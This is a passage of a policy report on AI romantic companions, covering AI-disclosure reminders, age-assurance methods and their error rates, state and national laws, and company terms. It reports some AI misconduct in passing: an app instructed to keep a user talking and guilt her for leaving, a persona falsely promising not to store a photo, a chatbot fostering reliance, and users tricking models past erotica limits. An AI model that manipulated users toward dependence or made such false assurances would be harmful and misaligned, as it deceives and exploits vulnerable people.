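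None of these studies tested how repeated reminders that a partner is an AI affect attachment, time spent or distress among people in companion relationships. Legislators chose reminder intervals of one and three hours without that kind of evidence.

### The case against reminders, and the replies

The main objection to reminders is that they don't correct a mistake. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, made this objection in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises it.

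Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could make matters worse. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness. Reminding them that it isn't human could encourage them to confide more. It could also sadden users who draw comfort from a companion while regretting that it is artificial, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox". Someone with nobody else to talk to might feel lonelier. In the most extreme cases, they warn that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the companion. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed that wish.

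The argument about confiding is the weakest part. If Ana already confides in Daniel because he is software, telling her so again gives her no new reason to confide. The final message shows that a young person had the wish, but not that a notice prompted it. The point about loneliness is more persuasive because it needs only the plausible assumption that a painful fact hurts more when someone brings it up.

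New York state legislator Alex Bores has given the most direct reply to critics of these reminders. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the process. Bores and the critics agree about what users know, but disagree about how a reminder affects them in the middle of a conversation. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. A reminder might help Ana put the phone down on an ordinary evening and hurt her on the night her sister goes into hospital.

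Some researchers who study chatbot addiction also favour reminders. According to Neuroscience News, they suggest that messages in the chat saying the bot is not human could help, but they did not test this. Among the emotionally attached users they studied, building relationships with people helped most.

People who know at first that they are talking to an AI can also become less certain over time. *RealityTest* includes them in its category for companions and role-play. Only seven of the 356 reports behind the benchmark fell into that category, so the problem may be rare. Judging by the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people with delusional thinking, it can be serious when it happens. Having written the persona doesn't protect such a user, but a notice might help because it comes from outside the character.

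Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when to send reminders and when to withhold them, since a reminder during a conversation about loneliness may do more harm than one during small talk. Washington and New York require reminders at fixed intervals, so an operator may add some at better moments but can't skip one that falls due at a bad moment.

### Four things a notice could say

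| Notice | Would Ana already know? | Do these companion laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | Yes | Yes, on the triggers above |
| It is time for a break | Partly; she may lose track of time | For minors in California (SB 243) and Oregon |
| The company can change or end the persona | Perhaps not | No |
| How the company uses what she has said | Probably not in detail | No |

A break reminder addresses heavy use directly, and it has the advantage of not telling someone who wrote the character what Daniel is. But neither state requires break reminders for adults, and Washington doesn't require them for minors either.

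Ana knows that she invented Daniel, so she may assume that he is hers to keep. Her text is hers in practice, since she can copy it, but she may not realise that the replies depend on a model that the company can replace overnight, as OpenAI did in August 2025. A service can also close, as the companion app Soulmate did, according to Scientific American. If the company notified Ana about this when she first saved a persona, and again well before it retired a model, she could export the memories or decide how much to invest in him.

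Oregon comes closest to regulating what a companion tells users about its permanence, and only for minors. If a companion promised a 15-year-old that it would always be there, a lawyer could argue that the promise was a material misrepresentation of its capabilities. If that argument succeeded, the operator would have to take reasonable measures to prevent such promises, but it would not have to warn users that the companion might disappear.

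Data use is the other gap. Campos-Castillo told Higley that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists and other medical professionals. Someone who confides in Daniel because he won't gossip may be thinking about the character and forget that a company stores the conversation. General privacy laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, require companies to explain what they collect and why, but companies usually do this in a policy that people accept when they open an account. Ana opened her account to write work emails, so a short notice when the chatbot first saves something intimate would come at a more useful time. It could explain who can read the information, whether the company trains models on it, and how to delete it. The notice still wouldn't help her sister, who has never used the chatbot but whose illness is now in the service's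 memory.

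## Can a service tell whether the user is an adult?

The strictest rules for companions protect only users under 18, but a chatbot service usually doesn't know how old its users are. Every way of checking age either lets some minors through or delays many adults, and the errors are largest for users near 18. User-built companions make this harder, because an account may be months old before anything romantic happens in it.

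### How each method works

The simplest method is self-declaration. The user types a birth date or ticks a box, and the service accepts the answer without checking it. A 15-year-old can pass by entering an earlier birth year.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and software reads the birth date. The user then takes a live selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. ChatGPT uses an outside company, Persona, for this. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona gives OpenAI the date of birth but not the document, and deletes the images within seven days. The date is about as reliable as the document, but the method can't confirm the age of adults who have no document or won't show one.

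Face-based estimation needs only a photo. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age, and the service compares that estimate with a threshold. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) describes face-based estimation as the most widely adopted statistical method and finds gaps in the data that companies use to train and test it.

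A service can also predict a user's age from behaviour the account already shows. *Part E* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government funded, lists clues such as school year, electoral enrolment, purchases and patterns of device use. Conversations give a chatbot company an unusually rich source of such clues.

The newest method is an age signal from the device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup. As Eichen and Leong explain, an app must request the signal when the user downloads and launches it, and receives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The Act doesn't require anyone to prove the age they enter, so the signal is a form of self-declaration. It may still be more accurate than the usual kind, because a parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to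 lie than a teenager who wants to use a companion app.

### A face check in numbers

The US standards agency NIST runs the main public test of face-based estimation. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report that the agency updated in August 2025, measured how often algorithms put people of each age above a threshold. A service that wants only adults usually sets the threshold well above 18 and sends everyone who looks younger to a second check, such as a document. The results then follow from two sums:

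minors who pass = Σ n_a · p_a(T), over ages a below 18

adults held = Σ n_a · (1 − p_a(T)), over ages a of 18 and above

Here n_a is the number of users aged a, T is the threshold, and p_a(T) is the share of people aged a whom the algorithm estimates to be T or older. For one of the best algorithms, from the company Idemia, p_a(25) was 0.1% at age 14, 0.5% at 15, 0.8% at 16, 1.9% at 17, 3.0% at 18, 5.7% at 19 and 10.2% at 20.

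Suppose a service has 1,000 users of each age from 14 to 20. The table applies the measured rates to these users and includes an algorithm from Yoti, another large supplier, for comparison.

| Algorithm and threshold | Minors who pass, out of 4,000 | Adults aged 18 to 20 held, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 25 | 33 | 2,811 |
| Idemia, 28 | 12 | 2,940 |
| Yoti, 25 | 133 | 2,512 |
| Yoti, 28 | 37 | 2,856 |

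At a threshold of 25, Idemia's algorithm stops more than 99% of the minors but also 94% of the young adults. Those adults can still get in by showing a document. If one in ten of them refused, about 280 of the 3,000 young adults would lose access to the adult service. Ana, at 38, would almost always pass. The burden falls on people in their late teens and early twenties, close to the age group in which chatbot romance is most common, according to surveys.

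These averages hide large differences between groups. With one Innovatrics algorithm, about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa passed at a threshold of 25, compared with 2% of boys from the same region and none of the boys from Eastern Europe. The test photos were also better than most selfies. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a results page for another algorithm, describes them as pictures from interviews at immigration offices, with plain backgrounds and glasses removed. The test did not cover make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera.

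Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in NIST's test, at an age threshold of 25, was 1.7% in May 2026, give or take a point. Suppliers' own figures look better. Yoti's testing, which Biometric Update also covered, estimated that 99.3% of 13-to-17-year-olds were under 21. In NIST's 2025 results, 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 passed Yoti's newest algorithm even at a threshold of 25. Different photos may explain the gap, but a regulator should prefer NIST's figure because it is independent.

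*Part D* of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded that face-based age estimation works well enough to use. It acknowledged a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, as Biometric Update reported, and said errors become very rare outside a reasonable buffer. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, reanalysed the data and disagreed, finding that one recommended system would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as older than 16. If that is right, the choice of supplier matters much more than the trial's general conclusion suggests.

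### What companies do now

OpenAI began predicting ages across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model considers how old the account is, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. The help page also lists the general topics they talk about. If the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the teenagers' version, which limits romantic role-play, among other things.

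The prediction can change later. If OpenAI moves an adult's account into the teenagers' version, the adult receives an email and can appeal with a selfie or a government document, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms an age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. OpenAI also says verification isn't available to every account, and that its mobile apps were wrongly showing the option to some people who couldn't use it.

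ChatGPT's age detection has mistaken adults for minors and minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were stuck in the teenagers' version and thought that proving their age invaded their privacy. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that the system took minors for adults 12% of the time. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers expected minors to find ways past the protections.

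OpenAI's rate of 12 per cent is about fifteen times the share of minors who pass the face check in the Idemia example. The comparison makes the face check look better than it is, because the check gets its low rate by stopping nearly every young adult. OpenAI could lower its rate by requiring more confidence before it treats someone as an adult, but more adults would then get the teenagers' version.

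If Ana's service worked this way and wrongly predicted that she was a minor, Daniel could suddenly stop answering as a partner until she sent in a selfie or her passport. Her account and instructions would remain.

Character.AI went further and removed minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after a few weeks of daily time limits that started at two hours. To identify minors, it combines its own prediction model with outside checks. It still offers them other features, such as interactive stories. Ana cannot see who talks to the Daniel persona she published, so only a check like this keeps a 14-year-old from chatting with it.

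A role-play service can realistically exclude minors. Doing so also reduces the operator's legal duties because, as Eichen and Leong read Adam's Law, an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. A company whose chatbot helps millions of teenagers with homework has much more to lose by excluding them.

### What the operator has to know

Laws that protect minors must specify how sure an operator has to be that a user is a minor before the protections apply. The main approaches range from requiring action only after someone tells the operator that a user is a minor to requiring age checks for everyone.

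| Law | What the operator must know or do about age |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Act if it knows the user is a minor |
| Washington | Act if it knows, or if it directs the chatbot to minors |
| Oregon | Act if it knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Georgia | Carry out risk-based age assurance where the chatbot may produce sexually explicit content |
| Colorado | Estimate every user's age by a commercially reasonable or generally accepted method |
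| California, Adam's Law | Determine every user's age, or give everyone the minors' protections |
| GUARD Act (proposed in Congress) | Verify every user, and keep minors away from AI companions |

Suppose a 15-year-old gives a false birth year, uses a chatbot for algebra homework, and months later starts a romance with it. Under SB 243, the operator has to act only if it knows she is a minor. She may have mentioned her age in a conversation, and the service's memory may give the model the note "is in tenth grade" every evening. SB 243 leaves open whether information stored in a database but unread by any employee counts as the company's knowledge, so a company that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to look for signs of a user's age.

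Oregon's standard removes most of that incentive. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to require companies to act on signals and inferences about age, and months of chats about tenth-grade algebra are a strong signal that a user is a minor. But an adult who teaches algebra produces a similar signal, and Oregon doesn't explain how an operator should tell the teacher from a student.

Georgia ties its age-check duty to content, so a chatbot that might produce sexually explicit material needs a check proportionate to that risk. An affectionate but chaste boyfriend persona might never trigger a check, although it could still foster dependence.

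Colorado's duty begins in January 2027 under *HB 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The state attorney general's draft rules also cover when an operator has wilfully disregarded clear and convincing information that a user is a minor (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). An operator that estimates a user's age once and then ignores what the user says could therefore still be at fault.

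Adam's Law relies on the device signal for apps. A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, on the website as well as in the app. If the developer has its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead, so the 15-year-old's remarks about school could outweigh an "adult" signal from her mother's tablet.

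In a browser, where there may be no age signal, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, a phrase taken from California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that draft regulations under that law would accept facial age estimates, government documents and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. California would thus reject self-declaration in a browser, though it accepts much the same kind of evidence from a phone.

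The GUARD Act is the strictest of these. The version introduced in October 2025 would require every chatbot user to have an account and would freeze existing accounts until their holders proved their age. A typed birth date would not be enough. The freeze would at least reach users who signed up long before they began a romance with a chatbot.

### Britain and Australia

Romance alone doesn't trigger age checks in either country. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimates, document checks and credit-card checks, but not self-declaration. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, including platforms where they publish characters. It also covers search services, which Ofcom takes to include chatbots that search the web. A private conversation with Daniel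 that involves no sharing, searching or pornography can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties wouldn't cover Daniel's affectionate messages, which are legal.

Australia's online safety regulator has registered industry codes that name AI companion chatbots. Since March 2026, the codes have required services whose chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from minors, using age assurance where the risk warrants it. Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots. A 15-year-old in Sydney could therefore have a non-sexual AI boyfriend without the service breaking any of these rules, whereas four US states would require the operator to try to prevent it.

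### When the romance starts after sign-up

A dedicated companion app can ask for proof of age at sign-up, because everyone who signs up wants a companion. A general chatbot has no separate sign-up for companionship, and romances there often begin unplanned.

A service can check every user's age at the outset. This identifies a 15-year-old immediately, if the method works, and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as romance. The drawback is that, judging by the surveys of US adults described earlier, very roughly twenty adults would go through a check for each one in a romance with an AI companion. A single check also permanently misclassifies a teenager who borrows an adult's account. Continuous prediction from behaviour can correct such mistakes, but only by continuing to analyse what people say.

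A service could wait to check a user's age until a romance begins. Far fewer people would have to prove their age, but the service would have to recognise when that happens. Automatic labels make mistakes, as they did on Moore and colleagues' chat logs, and many of these relationships have no clear starting point. A late check is an even bigger problem. If it comes in April, when Ana talks to Daniel most nights, she must hand over her passport or lose him, which isn't much of a free choice. A teenager who is equally attached has a strong reason to cheat the check.

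A service can also give everyone the version made for minors. It then doesn't need to ask for documents or use a classifier that might misjudge a user's age. But adults would lose the romance entirely, and under Adam's Law they would also get the children's limits on memory and time. Only a parent may lift those limits, so an adult who had not proved her age could not remove them.

A mixture looks more workable than any of these alone. The service could withhold romance from every account until it had some evidence that the user was an adult, and ask for that evidence at the first romantic request, before any attachment had formed. People who only wanted help with emails would never have to provide it. The model would have to decline the first advance, which the chat logs suggest chatbots have tended not to do. Existing relationships would need a long grace period. Adam's Law doesn't quite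 permit this, because it requires services to give unchecked accounts all of the minors' protections.

### Privacy and free speech

A document check is more sensitive on a companion service than in an off-licence because it can link a person's legal name to their intimate conversations. The documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which people had submitted largely to appeal decisions about their age.

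Defenders of age checks reply that better designs collect less. Persona deletes its images, a cryptographic proof can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else, and a device signal gives only an age bracket. *A Victory for Children*, a statement from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, a sponsor of Adam's Law, calls that signal privacy-protective. Predicting age from behaviour requires no document, but it also reduces privacy because it draws inferences from the user's habits and the subjects they discuss. An adult on ChatGPT who dislikes that can stop it only by verifying their age.

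In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes checking every user's age and proposes an opt-in flag instead. A parent would set the flag once on a child's device, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adult users would not have to prove their age. The weakness is that children whose parents don't set the flag would be treated as adults, and they may well be the children who are least supervised in other ways.

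In the United States, the constitutional argument starts from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Texas required websites to verify ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking age is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material. Under that test, a state must show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

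*Paxton* supports a state that wants to require age checks for explicit role-play. It gives less support for checks on conversations with a persona like Daniel, who restores boats and asks about Ana's shifts. Most romantic conversation isn't obscene even for a 15-year-old, and far less than a third of what a general chatbot produces is sexual, whereas the Texas law upheld in *Paxton* covers sites where more than a third is. Checking every user would also make adults prove their age before getting help with tax returns.

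Later rulings have been mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age verification on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The next month a federal appeals court declined to rule on the age checks in California's social media law because they had not yet taken effect. Adam's Law takes its browser standard from that California law. In December a federal judge in Texas provisionally blocked a law requiring app stores to verify every customer's age and get parents' consent for minors' downloads. He compared it to making bookshops check everyone's age at the door.

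California can distinguish its system from the Texas one because its signal doesn't block downloads or require documents. It can also argue that Adam's Law regulates how a product treats children, not which ideas they may read, and that operators don't have to check anyone if they give all users the protected version. That last argument is risky because in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling adults books that might corrupt the young, since it left adults with only what was fit for children. An adult who wants a companion and refuses a check could make the same complaint. The state's best answer is that a quick, private check is available, so whether the law survives may depend on how quick and private the checks become.

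### What no check reaches

In August Ana moves Daniel to her own computer, and after that no service can check her age. A 15-year-old with a decent laptop could do the same. A packaged chat program might have to request California's age signal from the operating system, but the model parameters and the text file describing the boyfriend are only data and can't make that request. A site that hosts the parameters could check ages before a download, but copies would soon circulate without the check.

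Running a model at home takes some skill and equipment, so most teenagers will probably keep using the services that are easiest to reach. But those most attached to a companion have the most reason to learn how. If a service stops a companion from being affectionate until the user proves their age, with a passport for example, some users will take the persona text and saved memories somewhere that has neither age checks nor crisis referrals.

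## What do companies' terms allow, and whom do they make responsible?

When Ana opened her account to write work emails, she accepted a contract that now also covers Daniel. If the service is ChatGPT, that contract makes her the owner of everything Daniel writes and responsible for it, although OpenAI controls the model. OpenAI's terms don't prohibit the romance itself, and the limits users run into come mostly from the model.

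### Romance and erotica

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexual role-play involving minors and anything else that sexualises a child. They also restrict the use of a real person's image or voice without consent, which could affect someone who models a companion on an ex. An adult's romance with an invented character breaks none of these rules.

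In January 2024, OpenAI's policies barred users from publishing custom chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" in its store, although Quartz found AI girlfriends there within days. The current policies have no such rule.

OpenAI's policies don't list erotica between adults as a banned use, but ChatGPT still restricts it. Someone who tricks the model into writing an explicit scene may therefore break the rules even if no rule forbids the scene itself, because OpenAI separately bans circumventing its safeguards. Penalties can include losing the account, and the companion with it.

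Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned erotic chats, and Google's policy of December 2024 banned content made for sexual gratification. Neither rule covers romance without sexual content. However, *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 14 platforms in summer 2025, reported that Google's Gemini enforced a strict ban on companionship and blocked most role-play. Even so, one of the study's interviewees had used Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for an AI romance.

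### The adult mode that never launched

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reports that the mode would have allowed explicit text but still blocked explicit images, audio and video. OpenAI planned to release it in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

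In March OpenAI postponed the mode again to work on higher priorities, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition from inside and outside the company. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Age prediction was another obstacle. If ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users under 18, as The Decoder reports, the 12% error rate mentioned earlier would mean treating about 12 million of them as adults.

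OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority reported. By early September 2026, the mode had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Shelving the mode kept explicit chat away from minors the system had mistaken for adults. It did much less to limit attachment, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to the warm chatbots without any erotica. Ana could find Daniel just as hard to give up even if he never wrote anything explicit.

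### Who owns Daniel's words

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, Ana's messages are "Input" and Daniel's replies are "Output". Ana keeps her rights in the Input, and OpenAI assigns her any rights it has in the Output. It may have none to assign, since US copyright law requires a human author. The terms also state that other users may receive similar output, so Ana can't stop a stranger's chatbot from sharing Daniel's traits, such as restoring boats.

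Ownership lets Ana copy Daniel's instructions and messages to another service, but it doesn't let her use them however she likes. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train models meant as substitutes for its own. When Ana loads a persona file into a model at home, she is only giving it instructions, not training it. If she fine-tuned it on months of Daniel's old messages to sound more like him, she would arguably break the rule, because the home version would replace the one on ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably had commercial rivals in mind, but the wording also covers people who train a model for their own use.

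The same terms make Ana responsible for "Content", which means both the input and the output. She must judge whether a reply is accurate and suitable before relying on it, and she uses it at her own risk. She also guarantees that she has every permission needed for what she types, which on a literal reading includes her sister's permission to mention the illness.

This doesn't match well with who controls what. Ana can be expected to answer for the paragraph she wrote, and perhaps for what she does with a reply, but she can't read a reply before the model produces it.

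### Who pays if something goes wrong

OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone paying $20 a month. Users also agree to take disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions and jury trials, with exceptions such as small claims. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. Ana's 30 days probably ran out while she was still using the chatbot for emails. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, and courts might not enforce every clause.

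OpenAI's terms require businesses, but not individuals, to indemnify the company, which means covering its costs if a third party sues it. Ana therefore wouldn't have to reimburse OpenAI if a stranger sued it over something Daniel wrote.

OpenAI's *Business terms* make a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models responsible for all activity under its account. The company must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, which ban manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, so an app that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye could be in breach. But an app doesn't need OpenAI's prior approval just because it uses one of its models, so the app could have gone live without OpenAI seeing the hidden instruction to keep Ana talking.

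Running a model at home can put more of the legal risk on the user. Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, the model in Kirk and colleagues' trial, requires anyone who uses it, including individuals, to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. Ana would therefore take on a duty that ChatGPT's terms don't impose on her. The risk to her is small while nobody else talks to Daniel, but it would grow if she let others use her copy. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues tested, comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes no such general duty.

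### What can change without notice

OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice before it changes its terms in ways that materially harm users. If it discontinues a service, it promises advance notice and a refund for anything prepaid. Neither promise clearly covers replacing one model with another inside ChatGPT, the change most likely to alter a companion.

In practice, OpenAI usually gives some warning, but the length varies. *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* (Good, 2026) reported the removal of GPT-4o two weeks before it happened. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, lists 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. GPT-5.6 Sol became available to paying users on 9 July 2026 and is due to be removed from the chat service on 23 December. A companion built on it in July would have had the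 same model for less than six months.

A model's manner can also change while its name stays the same. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the change affected only the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. A subscriber who reached that limit during a long evening's conversation could therefore find their companion curter afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that people with AI partners experienced new models and guardrails as more disruptive than the opinions of friends, online communities or the public.

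OpenAI can also suspend or close an account if its use could harm OpenAI's users, and Ana is one of them. Under that wording, OpenAI could close her account and end Daniel because it thought he was bad for her, though she could appeal. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* add that both automated systems and human reviewers look for violations, so a reviewer may read an intimate conversation.

### The terms of companion platforms

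*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms and privacy policies of six services that offer romantic companions. Three were Western (Replika, Nomi and the companion character Ani on xAI's Grok) and three were Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two of the researchers coded every document and the others checked their work, but the team did not measure how often the coders agreed.

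The table sets their findings on the Western services, in versions from 2023 to 2025, beside the terms already described.

| Terms | Adult romance | Persona and chats | Changes and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January and November 2026 | No rule against it; the model restricts erotica | User owns and is responsible for both sides of the chat; can opt out of training | Notice of harmful changes to the terms; no clear promise about models |
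| Grok, November 2025 | Open from age 13, with a warning about "sexual situations" | User keeps copyright; xAI may share content for "any purpose"; can opt out of training | A new date on the terms counts as notice |
| Replika, February 2023 | Adults only | User keeps copyright but grants a permanent, irrevocable licence; no opt-out | Operator may remove content or close accounts |
| Nomi, last substantially revised in 2023 | Adults only | User keeps copyright; operator may use content in a sale of the service; no opt-out | Operator may remove objectionable content or close accounts |
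| Llama 3.1 licence, July 2024 | No rule against it | User owns any changes she makes and indemnifies Meta | Meta cannot alter a copy on the user's disk |

On all three Western services, users keep the copyright in what they write but give the company such broad rights that owning the copyright makes little difference. Nomi's clause goes furthest, letting the company treat chat histories as part of what a buyer acquires. All six services use conversations to train or improve their models. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao let users refuse, and Zhumengdao's users have to write to the company to do so.

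A company that promises not to train on someone's chats can't ignore the promise just because another clause gives it wider rights, so Zhan and colleagues go too far when they argue that permanent licences cancel out even these opt-outs. Their stronger argument is that people consent when they sign up, before they are attached, and disclose the most afterwards. Once a company has trained a model on those disclosures, the user can't meaningfully withdraw them.

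The researchers did not compare romantic services with ordinary ones, but they note that similar clauses appear in both. OpenAI, for example, also uses ChatGPT conversations to improve its services unless the user opts out, and it collects consent at sign-up. The gap between consent and disclosure may be wider for someone like Ana, because she didn't join for companionship.

### When someone else owns the character

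Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who had been in romances with AI, recruited mainly through online communities. Nine had created their own partners, and eight had fallen for existing characters on public platforms. These eight depended on the character's author as well as the company. One woman learned that her partner's author had sold him, and she wrote a farewell story to give the relationship an ending. She had also seen that an annoyed author could hide or delete a character, and she compared losing access to a break-up.

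Publishing a character can also hurt its creator. Another interviewee was upset to see strangers post about happy, intimate conversations with a character she had shaped. Ana might feel the same about the published Daniel. If she withdrew him, she would end the conversations of several thousand other people, some of whom may value theirs as much as she values hers.

Eleven of the 17 participants wanted to preserve the memory of the relationship, and many saved screenshots or whole chat histories. Only four of the 14 platforms let users export a full history. Deletion could also be difficult. A Nomi user said the only real way to erase his chats was to delete the character, and another person kept getting promotional texts from an app after she had closed her account. These experiences are too few to establish how common such problems are, but the export figure comes from the researchers'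 own review of the platforms.

### What developers tell models to do about attachment

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2025, the same month Altman promised erotica. A passage quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new section called "Respect real-world ties", which tells models to avoid patterns that encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI gave the section its highest rank, so a user's custom instructions should not be able to override it.

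OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. This definition doesn't cover a romance that does neither. When the model sees signs of reliance, it is supposed to encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI reported that a model update on 3 October 2025 led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. These figures come from the company's own evaluations and don't show how many such replies remain.

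In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that personalisation in its own products would never override any rule above the lowest rank. It encouraged businesses building on its models to follow the same principles but did not require them to. OpenAI has also pledged, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, not to optimise replies for time on the service that doesn't benefit the user. The companion app's instruction to keep Ana talking has the aim that OpenAI pledged to avoid.

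OpenAI has since revised the document several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified which "relational interactions" with teenagers are suitable. The October 2026 revision reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency and care, and added advice on memory and personalisation.

One instruction from Anthropic, quoted in a comment on *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, told Claude not to let users develop emotional attachment to or dependence on it. The commenter objected that this could hurt people who have no other relationships. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is less strict and lets Claude give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while helping that person find support elsewhere. This seems the better rule for a user like Ana. A model that refuses all attachment has to turn her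 away, but one that follows the constitution can ask how her sister is and whether the two have talked.

### Where rules and behaviour diverge

ChatGPT's version for teenagers is the most recent test of whether a published limit works. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026, the company barred it from suggesting that it had personal feelings for the user. Less than two months later, Common Sense Media published tests that found the promised guardrails were not working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas and gave the product that rating. The rating covers the whole product, so it doesn't measure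 how often the chatbot tells teenagers it loves them.

Some divergence between a company's rules and its chatbot's behaviour is hard to avoid, because companies train behaviour instead of programming it line by line. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, acknowledges that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate decisions and partly from how those decisions generalise, sometimes in ways nobody intended. So a company can have a rule against encouraging reliance and still have a chatbot that calls someone its wife, though this is a weaker excuse once users have reported the behaviour for a year.

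Users may also misunderstand the terms because they trust the people behind a service. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees trusted Nomi partly because its staff had insisted that his data was encrypted. Zhan and colleagues found a warning in Nomi's terms that transmissions "may be unencrypted". Both could be true, for instance if the company encrypts stored chats and its lawyers added the warning as a precaution, but a user can't tell from the terms.

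The persona can also make promises that the company hasn't made. A woman with a partner on ChatGPT told Ma and colleagues that she had hesitated to send him a photo of herself, but did so after he assured her that he wouldn't store it. The model had no control over what the service stored. OpenAI's current terms allow it to use whatever people upload to run and improve its services, though users can opt out of having their content used for training. The terms also supersede any earlier agreement about those services. If Daniel gave Ana the same assurance, she would find it very hard to hold OpenAI to it under the contract.

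## Whom have regulators and state prosecutors pursued?

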